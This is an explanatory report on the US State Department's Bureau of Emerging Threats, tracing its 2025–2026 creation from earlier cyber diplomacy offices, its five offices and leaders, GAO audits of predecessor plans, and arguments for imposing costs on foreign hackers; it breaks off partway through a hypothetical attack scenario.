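# The US State Department's Bureau of Emerging Threats

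## What the Bureau of Emerging Threats is and how it was created

The Bureau of Emerging Threats (ET) is the part of the US State Department that deals with security threats from cyberattacks, artificial intelligence (AI), quantum technology, space weapons and attacks on critical infrastructure such as power, water, hospitals and telecommunications. Its work is mostly diplomatic. It presses other governments to act against these threats and represents the department when US agencies decide together how to respond.

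The bureau became widely known on 23 March 2026, when ABC News reported in *State Department launches effort to counter cyberattacks, AI risks from Iran, others* that the department had formally launched it. Officials told the network that the bureau would anticipate and respond to hostile uses of advanced technology and focus on Iran, China, Russia, North Korea and foreign terrorist organizations. The United States and Israel had begun military action against Iran in late February. At the time of the report, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend US civilian networks, was investigating a breach at the medical technology company Stryker, apparently by pro-Iranian hackers.

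The department's plans for the bureau predated the war and were not a response to it. Secretary of State Marco Rubio had announced ET eleven months earlier, the core of the bureau came from existing offices, and its senior official was speaking for it in public by February 2026.

### Where a bureau sits and what it can do

The Secretary of State runs the department with two deputies. The under secretaries, whom the President appoints and the Senate confirms, rank below them. The statute on the department's organization, as reproduced on congress.wiki, allows up to six under secretaries and requires that one cover arms control and international security. Each under secretary oversees a group of bureaus that the department calls a "family" and labels with a letter. ET belongs to the "T" family, which the under secretary for arms control oversees.

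An assistant secretary usually heads a bureau and, according to the State Department's *Student Internship Program Brochure*, reports to an under secretary. Most of a bureau's daily work happens in its offices, which are small. In the department's 2025 plans, the Office of East African Affairs had 16 posts and the Office of China Coordination, one of the larger offices, had 42.

ET is a functional bureau, meaning it covers a subject across all countries. Regional bureaus each manage relations with the countries in one part of the world, and US embassies answer to them. ET therefore has no embassies of its own and depends on the regional bureaus and their diplomats to carry its messages abroad.

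The statute lets the Secretary delegate functions to lower-ranking officials, and a bureau has only the functions the Secretary gives it unless Congress has written its duties into law. A bureau like ET can draft the US position on an issue, negotiate, warn or lobby foreign governments, train partners and argue the department's case to other agencies. It cannot regulate American technology companies or bring criminal charges, and defending civilian networks in the United States is CISA's job.

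Even inside the department, other units hold several of the tools that ET would want. The reorganization that created ET placed the sanctions office under the under secretary for economic growth for day-to-day purposes, gave most work on export controls and technology protection to the new arms control and nonproliferation bureau, and assigned the department's own network defenders to the Bureau of Diplomatic Technology. ET's leaders strongly emphasize cost imposition, which means deterring attackers by penalizing them through measures such as sanctions, indictments or disruption of their networks. ET can propose these measures and recruit allies to support them, but others generally have to carry them out.

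### From Rubio's plan to the first notice to Congress

Rubio presented the reorganization to staff on 22 April 2025. According to Nextgov/FCW's *State Department moves cyber and intelligence bureaus under agencywide reorg*, the plan closed 132 offices and transferred supervision of the Bureau of Cyberspace and Digital Policy (CDP) from the deputy secretary to the under secretary for economic growth. CDP had handled all of the department's cyber and digital diplomacy since 2022. The plan also included a new Bureau of Emerging Threats, about which Rubio gave few details.

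The State Department gave more detail later that spring in a congressional notification, the formal notice that annual spending laws require a department to give Congress before or when it reorganizes. The notice goes to the committees that oversee and fund the department, and the reorganization can go ahead without a vote in Congress. The department's *Congressional Notification Transmittal Letter* (2025) covered more than 300 bureaus and offices and set 1 July 2025 as the target date. Its few lines on ET list the parts from which the department meant to assemble the bureau.

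Three of the four parts came from CDP:

- the Office of Global Policy, Plans and Negotiations
- the Office of International Engagement and Capacity Building
- the Office of Threat Management and Operational Coordination

Together these had made up CDP's International Cyberspace Security division, so ET took over all of it. According to OODA Loop's *What Does Restructuring State's Cyber Program Mean for the U.S.' Cyber Plan?*, the division's main duties were to coordinate US responses to cyberattacks and promote norms for how states behave in cyberspace.

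The fourth part, the Office of Emerging Security Challenges, came from the Bureau of Arms Control, Deterrence, and Stability. The State Department's archived December 2020 web page, *Office of Emerging Security Challenges*, describes a broad portfolio for a small unit, covering space security, missile defense cooperation with allies, the security of the polar regions, confidence-building measures in cyberspace, and the national security implications of AI. The page already included much of what officials presented as new in 2026.

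CDP survived, but its focus changed. It kept its work on communications and digital policy and absorbed the functions of three other units, including the office of the special envoy for critical and emerging technology. A new deputy assistant secretary for "Critical & Emerging Technologies" was to supervise the additions. The department now has separate bureaus handling emerging threats and emerging technologies. The drafters of the notification seem to have confused the two, since one of its charts labels ET the "Bureau of Emerging Technology".

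Nextgov/FCW mistakenly reported in April 2025 that Rubio's plan had moved the Bureau of Intelligence and Research (INR) under ET. INR is the department's own intelligence agency and a member of the US intelligence community, so the move would have made ET far more important. The notification sent to Congress a few weeks later kept INR among the bureaus that report to the Secretary and gave it the National and Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, a unit from the arms control side. The administration's budget request for fiscal 2027 also lists INR and ET separately. INR has its own assistant secretary post, for which a nominee emerged in July 2026, as Edwards (2026) reported in *Noblis' Ellen McCarthy Nominated Asst Secretary of State for Intelligence, Research*.

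### A bureau at work before its launch

The T family grew from three bureaus to five in July 2025, when two of its bureaus merged and three others joined. The five are arms control and nonproliferation, counterterrorism, international narcotics and law enforcement, political-military affairs, and ET.

In September 2025 some members of Congress tried to establish the bureau in law. The U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 5247* (2025) would order the Secretary to establish a Bureau of Emerging Threats and create an assistant secretary to lead it. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version by 28 votes to 19 on 18 September, and the vote tracker wtfvote.us, in *119-hr5247*, shows no action after that. Without such a law, the bureau depends on Rubio's reorganization, and a later secretary could presumably merge or close it the same way, by notifying Congress.

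The Senate confirmed Thomas DiNanno as under secretary that autumn. NSRI (2025), a research institute at the University of Nebraska, noted that he had led its wargames on strategic deterrence and had served as a deputy assistant secretary in the department's arms control bureau from 2018 to 2021. He was therefore already familiar with at least one part of ET, the Office of Emerging Security Challenges, which was in that same bureau in 2020.

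At the Munich Cyber Security Conference in February 2026, Anny Vu argued that the United States should move past reactive defense and change how adversaries weigh the risks of hacking it. The Record's *US needs to impose 'real costs' on bad actors* identified Vu as a senior official in ET. DiNanno credits ET with a recent inspection of Zhongshan, a Chinese research station in Antarctica, to check compliance with the Antarctic Treaty. It was the first US inspection there since 2012.

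The events of March 2026 were therefore mainly formalities and publicity. On Friday 20 March the department notified Congress of the bureau's creation, its second notice to Congress about ET. It probably sent another because the 2025 notice described a bureau of four inherited offices and promised further notices on staff and money, while the bureau that officials presented in 2026 had five offices with new names. The public announcement and the ABC News report followed on Monday 23 March, and on Tuesday DiNanno described the bureau to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee.

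The 20 March notice went out the same day the White House released a four-page AI policy framework, in which it urged Congress not to create new federal agencies to regulate AI. ET does not conflict with that advice, because its mandate does not make it a regulator.

### The mandate and the five offices

DiNanno's (2026) testimony, *Arms Control and Transforming International Security Functions at the State Department*, gives the fullest official account of ET's purpose. He told senators that the department had previously failed to anticipate or respond to the ways adversaries could turn new technology against the United States, and that Rubio created ET to close this gap. This overstates the earlier failure, because all four founding offices were already working on parts of the problem. It is more defensible to say that the work was scattered and that no bureau had it as its main business.

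DiNanno also called ET's remit "unbounded in terms of domain", extending from the seabed to outer space. The list of subjects has changed from one document to the next:

| Subject | State Department notice, spring 2025 | U.S. House of Representatives bill, September 2025 | Spokesperson in ABC News, 23 March 2026 | DiNanno, 24 March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Outer space | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
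| Cyberspace | Only through the offices moved from CDP | Military operations only | Yes | Yes |
| Quantum technology | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Critical infrastructure | No | No | Yes | Undersea cables and pipelines |
| Polar regions | No | Yes | No | Antarctic inspection |
| Lethal autonomous weapons | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Engineered bioweapons | Yes | Yes | No | No |

AI and space appear throughout. Bioweapons probably dropped out because DiNanno assigned enforcement of the Biological Weapons Convention, including a plan for an AI system to verify compliance, to the arms control and nonproliferation bureau. It is harder to explain why autonomous weapons disappeared, though the subject may have gone to one of the new offices without being mentioned. As the cyber row shows, the House bill would give ET a much narrower cyber role than the department has given it in practice.

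ABC News listed the five offices by name, but officials said little about what each would do. DiNanno's testimony describes the bureau's work by subject rather than by office, so the pairing below is inferred from the offices' names.

The Office of Cybersecurity appears to be the main successor to the three units from CDP. DiNanno said that ET leads the department's work, "alongside" CDP, on national security threats in cyberspace, and that it supports the President's new cyber strategy by helping to disrupt and degrade hostile operations. ET's offices are organized by type of threat, whereas the older units were organized by type of diplomatic work: negotiation, help to partners and incident response.

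One ET office is devoted to critical infrastructure security. The testimony's examples are subsea cables and pipelines, with little about infrastructure on land. For these, ET is to use diplomacy to deter adversaries and impose consequences on them. That emphasis makes some sense for a foreign ministry, because cables cross international waters and come ashore in many countries, while a power station in Ohio is a matter for CISA and the company that owns it.

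AI and quantum computing presumably fall to the Office of Disruptive Technology. DiNanno tasked ET with promoting American AI security as the international "gold standard" and penalizing adversaries who use AI systems maliciously. The first task is close to ordinary technology diplomacy, which CDP also conducts.

The Office of Space Security has the clearest predecessor, the Office of Emerging Security Challenges. Its likely tasks include countering China's space infrastructure in third countries, particularly in the Western Hemisphere, where DiNanno said the infrastructure gives Beijing a security advantage. ET also encourages allies to spend more on space security.

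The Office of Threat Assessment is the least explained of the five offices. INR already analyzes intelligence for the department's diplomats, and under the 2025 plan the Bureau of Diplomatic Security was to have an office of threat intelligence and a directorate for analyzing cyber adversaries. Officials have not said how the new office would differ from these. It might look further ahead, since the department's spokesperson, Tommy Pigott, has promised to address threats "in the decades ahead".

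### Who runs it

ET reports to DiNanno, and Vu runs it as senior bureau official, the title for someone who leads a State Department bureau without being its Senate-confirmed head. She is a career diplomat who specializes in China. Before ET, she was chargé d'affaires in Beijing, running the embassy in the absence of an ambassador. The Space Symposium's *Anny Vu* also lists posts as political chief at the American Institute in Taiwan, deputy China coordinator, and senior director for international organizations on the National Security Council during President Trump's first term.

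The department named two other leaders at the launch. One was Mary Bischoping, who had been the deputy assistant secretary responsible for Afghanistan and Pakistan. JNS's *US State Department launches Bureau of Emerging Threats* names the other as "Jan" Piechowski, a former deputy assistant secretary for public diplomacy in the Western Hemisphere bureau, while teiss' *US government launches new bureau to track cyber threats* names Jon Piechowski, a former counsellor for public diplomacy at the embassy in Madrid. These are almost certainly the same person, who held both posts, and "Jon" appears to be the right spelling. The teiss report also describes the bureau as "presently composed of three officials", which confuses its leadership with its staff.

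None of the three has a background in engineering or network defense, judging by the posts these reports list. David Small, a board member of the security firm Xcape, concluded in Computer Weekly's *US government launches Bureau of Emerging Threats* that the bureau's early output would lean toward sanctions and treaties, and that companies should keep CISA as their main contact in government. That is roughly what one would expect from a bureau of diplomats, though as noted above, another part of the department handles the sanctions.

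Vu still held her title in mid-April 2026, when she spoke at the Space Symposium. The 2025 organization chart included an assistant secretary for ET, but none was in place by the summer. AFSA (2026), the association that represents US diplomats, keeps a list of senior appointments that includes vacant posts, such as the one at INR. The list, as updated on 4 June, has no entry for emerging threats.

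### What officials left out

According to Computer Weekly, the department did not disclose ET's budget or staff size at the launch, or say how the bureau would work with CISA and the National Security Agency, which gathers electronic intelligence and has its own large cybersecurity role. DiNanno's testimony the next day gave spending totals only for the T family as a whole. The 2025 notification lists the number of posts in each office of the African and East Asian bureaus, but its chart for ET shows four offices without numbers.

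The division of labor with CDP also stayed vague. DiNanno's statement that ET "leads" on cyber threats "alongside" CDP can mean that ET is in charge or that the two share the lead. The difference may matter legally, because Congress wrote CDP and the position of its head into law in the Department of State Authorization Act of 2022.

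## Earlier State Department bureaus for cyber and technology

ET is the State Department's fifth arrangement for its cyber security diplomats since 2011. They have worked in the Secretary's office, in the economic bureau, informally for the under secretary for arms control, in CDP, and now under the arms control under secretary again. Throughout this period, some officials wanted the security work in its own unit, close to the department's other security bureaus. The department planned and approved such a unit, the Cyberspace Security and Emerging Technologies bureau (CSET), but never opened it. Others, including the sponsors of several bills in Congress, wanted one unit to handle security, the digital economy and human rights online, because the subjects overlap. CDP worked this way for three years.

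### The coordinator for cyber issues

The department opened the Office of the Coordinator for Cyber Issues in February 2011 as part of the Secretary's office. It was the first such office in any foreign ministry. Christopher Painter, a former federal prosecutor who had also worked at the National Security Council, ran it for its first six years and reported directly to the Secretary. By Painter's count, more than 25 countries, including Russia and China, later created similar posts.

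Painter described the office's work at a February 2018 hearing, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee published as *U.S. Cyber Diplomacy in an Era of Growing Threats* (2018). When an Iranian-sponsored botnet (a network of hijacked computers) was attacking US financial institutions, the office asked more than twenty governments to use their own powers against it, which Painter judged very effective. Long diplomatic pressure also helped persuade China to agree in 2015 not to use hacking to steal trade secrets for its companies. Painter said such theft then fell substantially, though by 2018 the reports were mixed. At the United Nations, the office helped win agreement that international law applies in cyberspace and that states should not attack each other's critical infrastructure in peacetime.

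Painter also conceded that the United States had deterred hostile governments poorly, and that norms mean little if those who break them face no consequences. ET's leaders now make nearly the same argument for imposing consequences.

In late August 2017 Secretary of State Rex Tillerson told Congress that the office would close. As Hinck (2017) recounts in *Is the State Department Reorganization Undermining Cyber Diplomacy?*, Tillerson listed the coordinator among 35 special envoys to downgrade to "eliminate redundancies", and proposed moving the office's 23 staff to the Bureau of Economic and Business Affairs. The cuts to special envoys addressed a real problem, since envoys sometimes fought the regional bureaus over who was in charge (Insurance Journal, 2017). But Tillerson also supported a budget cut of nearly 30 percent, so the closure was easy to read as a loss of interest.

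Painter objected mainly to the new reporting line. It placed the cyber diplomats several levels lower, under an assistant secretary responsible for economics, and Painter doubted that military cyber operations, deterrence and terrorists' use of the internet could receive full weight there. Painter wanted the head of cyber diplomacy to report to the Secretary or deputy secretary, or at least to the under secretary for political affairs, who oversees the regional bureaus and does not represent a single subject. Although Painter was defending a former office, the objection is reasonable, and it applies equally to a reporting line through security officials.

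Fidler was less sure that the office mattered. In *U.S. Cyber Diplomacy Requires More than an Office*, Fidler argued that keeping it made sense only if the White House treated cyber diplomacy as a priority, and that the White House was not doing so.

Deputy Secretary John Sullivan told senators in September 2017 that the downgrade was only a "first step". In January 2018, before the department had taken another, the House passed a bill to create a cyber office by law. On the day of Painter's hearing, Tillerson wrote to the committee proposing a new bureau. It would have combined cyber security and digital economic policy "under a single chain of command", headed by the under secretary for economic growth. The plan included strategies to impose consequences on particular adversaries. The first Trump administration therefore initially favored the combined design, and its officials evidently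 thought that design was compatible with a tough line on hackers.

### CSET, the security-only bureau

Tillerson's bureau never opened. By June 2018, under the next secretary, Mike Pompeo, officials were weighing four options for where to put its cyber and digital policy work. *Cyber Diplomacy* (2021), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes the briefing slides that set out these options. Three would have put all of the work under one under secretary, for economic growth, political affairs or arms control. The fourth would have given cyber security to the under secretary for arms control and digital policy to the under secretary for economic growth.

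The officials listed three drawbacks of the fourth option:

- it did not bring the work cleanly under one bureau
- it could make coordination harder on economic questions with a cyber security side
- it could complicate agreement on a single department position, because two senior officials would each own part of the subject

Pompeo chose it anyway. From mid-2018 the remaining cyber office reported informally to the arms control under secretary, and in June 2019 the department notified Congress of its plan to create CSET.

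The notice proposed 80 full-time staff and a budget of $20.8 million. The staff would have come from the cyber coordinator's office and the Office of Emerging Security Challenges, the arms control unit that ET later absorbed. According to CyberScoop's *State Department proposes new $20.8 million cybersecurity bureau*, a Senate-confirmed ambassador-at-large with the standing of an assistant secretary would have led the bureau, and its mission would have been to secure cyberspace, make cyber conflict less likely and "prevail in strategic cyber competition".

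The department justified CSET to Congress by saying it would bring cyber and technology security into line with other international security work, improve coordination with the national security agencies, and build technical skill inside the department. Internet governance, digital trade and data privacy would stay in the economic bureau, and internet freedom would stay in the Bureau of Democracy, Human Rights, and Labor. Officials considered these subjects "separate and distinct" from security.

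Eliot Engel, the Democrat who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, disagreed and put a hold on the notice. A hold has no legal force, but departments usually respect one. *State Reviews Plans for New Tech Bureau* (Bugos, 2021) reports that Engel objected because Congress and outside experts had repeatedly called for elevating economic interests and internet freedom along with security. The House committee had already approved a bill, with 29 co-sponsors, for a combined office.

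Experts disagreed about who should oversee the bureau. In March 2020 the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress had set up to study cyber strategy, recommended a bureau with CSET's name but wanted it to report to the under secretary for political affairs or someone more senior. Four months later the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence recommended a CSET bureau under the arms control under secretary, as the department had planned.

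Pompeo approved the bureau on 7 January 2021, less than two weeks before the administration left office. The State Department's *Secretary Pompeo Approves New Cyberspace Security and Emerging Technologies Bureau* (2021) cited the growing challenge from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea as the reason for the decision. Three weeks later, GAO found that the bureau still did not exist. Pompeo's successor, Antony Blinken, put its mission, scope and placement under review.

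### What the auditors found in 2020 and 2021

GAO examined the CSET plan twice, at the request of the leaders of the House Foreign Affairs Committee from both parties.

The first audit, GAO's *Cyber Diplomacy* (2020), found that the department had not consulted the agencies it works with abroad about its plan for a new bureau. Officials at the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, Justice and the Treasury told the auditors that they had no part in the plan and did not know about it. Homeland Security trains with foreign partners on protecting infrastructure, Justice investigates foreign hackers and helps other governments do so, and Commerce promotes American technical standards abroad. If the bureau did not know about this work, it could easily duplicate it.

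The State Department replied that the reorganization was an internal matter and that it did not know of any of the six agencies consulting it before reorganizing their own cyber units. GAO agreed that the law required no consultation. The department also told GAO that coordination with other agencies already avoided duplication and that it planned no changes to the process. This defense was harder to sustain, because the department had told Congress that CSET would improve that coordination.

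In the second audit, GAO asked for the analysis behind the plan. The department supplied the June 2018 slides and a memo in which officials recommended CSET to the Secretary. The memo and the notice later sent to Congress differed on the bureau's mission and on which offices to merge. The memo included no analysis to support the staff and budget figures and did not address the three drawbacks officials themselves had listed. The slides referred to a detailed review to decide which work belonged where, but neither the memo nor the notice mentioned it. The department also said it had consulted its own bureaus but gave the auditors no records of this and no one to interview.

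In its defense, the department said the cyber office had met no coordination problems since its informal move in mid-2018. GAO replied that this did not show the risk was absent, and that it could not check the claim with other bureaus. The experience still deserves some weight because it is the closest thing to a trial of the security-only design before ET, though the only account of how it went comes from the people who wanted to make the arrangement permanent.

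In its audits, GAO found that the department had not justified creating a security-only bureau, but it did not conclude that the idea was bad. Its recommendation also applied to "any new proposal."

### Why CDP combined the work

Blinken's review led to the opposite design. In October 2021, Nextgov's *Cybersecurity Is One of Five Pillars in State's Modernization Initiative* reported that he was working with Congress on a bureau for cyberspace and digital policy. The department opened the bureau (CDP) in April 2022.

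This time the department had followed both of GAO's recommendations. According to GAO's *Cyber Diplomacy* page on the first audit, it consulted senior officials from the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Commerce, the FBI, the National Security Council and the Office of the National Cyber Director. The page does not list the Departments of Energy and the Treasury, which the CSET planners had also left out. The department also spent months reviewing gaps in its staff's skills and lessons from earlier reorganizations.

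According to Love-Grayer (2025), in *Cyber Diplomacy*, CDP had three policy units, covering international cyberspace security, communications networks and policy, and digital freedom, and a fourth unit for planning and foreign assistance. The bureau's head was a Senate-confirmed ambassador-at-large who advised the Secretary on cyber and digital issues, and the bureau reported to the deputy secretary. This came close to what Painter had asked for in 2018.

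The State Department's *United States International Cyberspace & Digital Policy Strategy* of May 2024 later made the fullest case for combining the work. It argues that a country needs secure networks to build much of a digital economy. Russia and China also use UN bodies both to promote state control of the internet and to weaken accountability for hacking, so American diplomats face the governance and security disputes in the same forums. Commercial and security concerns overlap in physical equipment too, because undersea cables, cloud services and satellite networks are both commercial products and possible targets.

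The strategy describes Chinese hackers preparing to disrupt American infrastructure in a future conflict, North Korean cryptocurrency theft, and Iranian attacks on equipment in the water sector. CDP's leaders clearly knew about these threats, which is some evidence that the bureau did not neglect them despite its many other responsibilities. However, a strategy document cannot show how much time the bureau spent on them.

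CDP was slightly larger than CSET would have been. It received about $24 million in each of fiscal 2023 and 2024, with 108 positions, and requested about $25 million and two more positions for 2025. But CDP also handled economic and rights work, so CSET, with 80 people on security alone, would probably have had more diplomats working on security.

### The special envoy's office

The combined design still left out some of the department's technology work. In January 2023 the department created a separate Office of the Special Envoy for Critical and Emerging Technology, which reported directly to the Secretary. The office led the department's strategy on AI, quantum technology and biotechnology and coordinated the bureaus that worked on them.

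The division was clear enough for biotechnology, which has little to do with cyberspace, but not for AI. CDP officials told GAO that the two units overlapped where AI policy involved wider questions of internet governance. They said their own bureau's job was to cover broad cyber and digital topics and partnerships, while the envoy's was to use international partnerships on emerging technology. That distinction would often leave unclear who should lead a negotiation on AI. The department had split AI between two offices well before it created ET.

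### CDP's record in April 2025

Latesha Love-Grayer, a director at GAO, testified to a House subcommittee on 29 April 2025, a week after Rubio announced the plan that would break up CDP. The testimony drew mostly on GAO's earlier reports, so it did not assess Rubio's plan, but it is the best public account of how the combined bureau had performed.

CDP's main achievement was to raise the standing of cyber and digital policy within the department. Department officials told GAO that having a bureau headed by an ambassador brought support from senior leaders, cut through bureaucracy and made other bureaus pay attention. In 2023 the department led a delegation from Cyber Command (the military's cyber force), CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director that met Ukrainian deputy ministers and announced $37 million in cyber assistance. In 2024 the ambassador represented the United States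 in talks with Japan and the Philippines on cyber stability and data security. CDP's most useful work may have been training, since a functional bureau depends on embassies it does not run. It trained more than 250 cyber and digital officers between 2023 and March 2025, aiming to have one in every embassy.

These are mostly activities rather than results, and much of the praise came from the department itself. Love-Grayer told the subcommittee that GAO had not assessed progress toward the 2024 strategy's goals and that it was too early to tell whether CDP's efforts were producing measurable progress.

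Officials had deliberately left cyber responsibilities shared across the department, so CDP kept having to explain who did what. The human rights bureau still ran internet freedom programs alongside CDP's digital freedom unit. The narcotics and law enforcement bureau led on cybercrime, including the negotiations for the UN cybercrime treaty adopted in 2024. CDP was also trying to protect the department's lead in cyber diplomacy from other agencies and to hire specialists who could earn more at private companies.

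This record weakens any simple argument for either combining cyber and technology work in one bureau or dividing it. Combining three kinds of work in CDP did not end disputes over roles, because cyber issues affect almost everything the department does. But most of the overlaps that GAO described were between CDP and other units. They do not show that CDP's security and economic staff worked badly together, which would matter in deciding whether to separate them.

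### How far ET resembles CSET

| | CSET, as planned in 2019–2021 | ET, as launched in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Cyberspace security and the security side of emerging technologies | Cyberspace, AI, quantum technology, space and critical infrastructure |
| Inherited offices | The cyber coordinator's office and the Office of Emerging Security Challenges | CDP's three cyber security offices and the Office of Emerging Security Challenges |
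| Reporting line | Under secretary for arms control | Under secretary for arms control |
| Head | Senate-confirmed ambassador-at-large | Senior bureau official |
| AI | One of eight fields of emerging technology that an official named | Lead for the department on AI threats to national security |
| Digital economy | Economic bureau | CDP |
| Main adversaries | China, Russia, Iran and North Korea | The same four, and foreign terrorist groups |

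ET closely resembles CSET in scope and reporting line. It also brings back the June 2018 split between two under secretaries, so the three drawbacks officials listed then also apply now.

AI is much more prominent in ET's mandate than it was in the plans for CSET. Christopher Ford, an assistant secretary in the first Trump administration, said in October 2020 that CSET would need specialists in AI and machine learning, but also in quantum science, nanotechnology, biology, hypersonic systems, outer space, additive manufacturing (3D printing) and directed energy. In March 2026, DiNanno made ET the department's lead on AI-related threats, but ET did not inherit the main AI office. Schwartz and Wier (2025), in *One Beneficial Idea in the Trump Administration's Plans*, expected the bureau to build on the special envoy's work, but that work went to CDP.

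ET's under secretary is also in a stronger position than CSET's would have been. Schwartz and Wier, who both held senior posts in the department, write that its regional bureaus had sidelined the arms control under secretary since the post was created in 1999, and that administrations of both parties had often given important negotiations to outside envoys. The 2025 reorganization enlarged the under secretary's portfolio, and ET now shares an under secretary with the bureau that leads on cybercrime. CSET would not have had that link, and CDP never did.

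The plans differed most in how they affected existing work. CSET would have left the economic and human rights staff where they were. ET took the security division out of a combined bureau that had been running for three years. By then, Congress had given that bureau's head the lead on cyber policy in the Cyber Diplomacy Act of 2022. Pompeo had to get past a committee chairman's hold, but no such law stood in his way.

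## The case for one bureau devoted to security threats

Supporters of ET think having a separate bureau for security threats justifies breaking up CDP. They include the bureau's own leaders, Republican members of Congress and some people in the security industry. They argue that hostile governments now routinely use hacking, AI, satellites and sabotage to exert power, and that before ET, no State Department bureau had the main job of responding to these threats. Officials in the first Trump administration made much the same case for CSET, often in more detail.

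### Why supporters want a separate bureau

Pat Fallon, a Republican congressman from Texas, defended ET in National Review in April 2026. In *Emerging Threats Require Proactive American Innovation*, he argues that adversaries already use new technologies in the "gray zone", where a state can harm a rival without starting a war and plausibly deny what it did. His examples include Russia-linked attacks on US agencies, surveillance software in Chinese-made electronics and a Chinese operation involving the AI assistant Claude. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs told Computer Weekly that the threats the bureau is named for had emerged long ago. He noted that the campaign against Iran opened with cyber and space capabilities, and that AI is cutting the time military decisions take from days to minutes.

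Fallon also argues that the government should detect and deter threats earlier instead of waiting for an attack. This narrower point is more relevant to a diplomatic bureau than his comparison of the challenge to the Manhattan Project and the Apollo missions. That comparison suits the wider technology race better, since ET has no laboratories and builds nothing.

Supporters add that adversaries combine these methods. Keith Self, the Republican chair of the House Foreign Affairs Committee's Europe subcommittee, described airspace violations, sabotage of infrastructure and cyber intrusions in Europe as parts of the same style of warfare. He called a bureau that can anticipate such risks "essential", according to the committee's *Europe Subcommittee Chairman Self Delivers Opening Remarks at Full Committee Hearing* (2026).

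A government preparing to invade an island could first isolate it by cutting its undersea cables, jamming the satellites that might replace them and hacking its power company, all in the same week. Before 2025, the department would have split the response, with its arms control diplomats handling the jamming and CDP handling the hacking. In an October 2020 speech published by the State Department, Christopher Ford, the assistant secretary who promoted CSET, complained that no single bureau was responsible for coordinating the diplomatic response to the security side of both cyberspace and emerging technology.

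Supporters also want this work handled alongside nuclear and conventional arms control. Krell called ET's place under the arms control under secretary "the right instinct", because it treats cyber, AI and space as part of the same strategic discussion as older weapons. The subjects overlap. Some satellites warn of missile launches, so a government that lost them to jamming or hacking might fear that a nuclear attack was coming. *Integrated Arms Control in an Era of Strategic Competition*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, makes a related argument. It calls for "recoupling" arms control with deterrence and adapting it to rapid technological change.

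DiNanno told senators that the enlarged T family was meant to unite the department's security work and end "fragmented efforts". A single under secretary can settle a dispute between the diplomats who handle space and those who handle nuclear weapons, but the benefit is limited because the Pentagon controls the weapons themselves and the military's hackers.

The claim that a mixed bureau neglects threats is the most important for ET because it is the only argument directly against CDP. CDP's mission, as GAO describes it, is to promote both national and economic security. A bureau that helps American companies sell cloud services abroad has reason to stay on good terms with governments that its security staff may need to pressure. Commercial work also has regular deadlines, and companies complain when diplomats miss them, so it is easier to postpone preparing for an attack that may never come.

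This is plausible, but supporters have offered little evidence that it happened. DiNanno's testimony gave no example of CDP neglecting a threat. The State Department's 2024 cyber strategy made building coalitions against threats to critical infrastructure one of its main areas of action. ET also does some promotional work, on American AI security.

A tough line on hackers does not require a security-only bureau either. In testimony to a House subcommittee in April 2025, a witness from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington research institute, called for stronger punishment of hostile cyber activity and said the State Department should rally allies to impose it. The witness also recalled that members of both parties had spent years pushing the department to put its cyber, technology and emerging threats expertise in one bureau (FDD, 2025).

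### Vu's case for imposing costs

Vu set out the bureau's strategy at the Munich Cyber Security Conference in February 2026. According to The Record, the United States had for more than a decade mostly assumed that hackers would sometimes get in, and had built systems that could withstand them. Vu wanted the government to go further and be "proactive about disrupting adversaries by imposing real costs".

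The reasoning behind cost imposition is that an attacker weighs the likely gain from an attack against the effort it takes and the expected penalty. The expected penalty is the chance that the victim identifies the attacker, multiplied by the harm the victim can then do in return. Stronger network defenses make an attack harder, and backups reduce what it achieves, but neither does much to penalize a failed attempt, so the attacker can keep trying until an attack works. Identifying attackers more often and imposing heavier sanctions both raise the expected penalty.

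Experts have made similar arguments for years. *From Reaction to Action* (2020) urged the State Department to adopt a competitive posture in cyber diplomacy, partly because American inaction let adversaries set norms by their conduct. On this view, attacks that go unpunished gradually become acceptable. The Stimson Center (2025), another Washington think tank, argued that defense and resilience alone were not holding back the growth in cyber threats and that holding attackers accountable would add to deterrence.

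How well penalties work is uncertain. In *Deterrence and Accountability*, a paper in a joint project of the Stimson Center and the EU Institute for Security Studies, Grossman describes the effectiveness of deterrence in cyberspace as contested. Penalties probably work best on governments that still have something to lose. Iran was already at war with the United States when ET launched, so another round of sanctions on its hackers would have added little to the pressure it faced.

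An episode from April 2020 provides some of the better evidence for Vu's approach. The Czech Republic announced that it had detected preparations for cyberattacks on its health sector. The United States and several other countries then warned publicly that such attacks would have consequences, and no major attack followed. Ford said this was the first time like-minded states had jointly warned against a specific future cyberattack, and he believed the warning had an effect. It may have, but the Czech alert also gave hospitals time to protect themselves, so nobody can be sure which of the two prevented a major attack.

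The episode also shows that imposing consequences for bad behavior is not a new approach. The 2018 National Cyber Strategy called for a coalition of states to share intelligence, support each other's accusations and impose consequences together. State Department officials later told GAO that enforcing consequences for rule-breakers deters bad behavior by making it less worthwhile. ET's strategy therefore differs from earlier ones mainly in emphasis.

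Penalties also depend on allies, because an attacker penalized only by the United States can still bank, travel and buy equipment elsewhere. As The Record pointed out, Vu was asking allies for coordinated action while the United States withdrew from several groups that organize it, including the Global Forum on Cyber Expertise and a European center on hybrid threats. Vu replied that the withdrawals removed redundancies, which is true only if other channels can do the same work.

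When the department launched the bureau in March, Vu told ABC News that the team would use "foreign policy and all tools of national power". In testimony the next day, DiNanno said ET would move the department from reacting to "Sputnik moments" to anticipating them, a reference to the Soviet satellite launch that surprised the United States in 1957. IANS's *US faces twin nuclear threat* reported that he also described the department's role in more traditional terms at a hearing that month, saying its goal is diplomacy and managing alliances and it needs to share information to counter new threats.

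### How the bureau would respond to an attack

Suppose hackers working for a foreign intelligence service break into an American maker of hospital equipment, erase its computers and stop its deliveries to hospitals in the United States and several allied countries. The breach at Stryker suggests the example is realistic. ET's role in some of the steps below is inferred from its mandate, the offices it inherited and how earlier cyber diplomats worked.

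The company has to restore its systems, with help from private security firms and CISA. ET has no role in the repairs. Its diplomats could warn foreign governments whose hospitals use the same equipment, although CISA can also contact its counterparts abroad directly.

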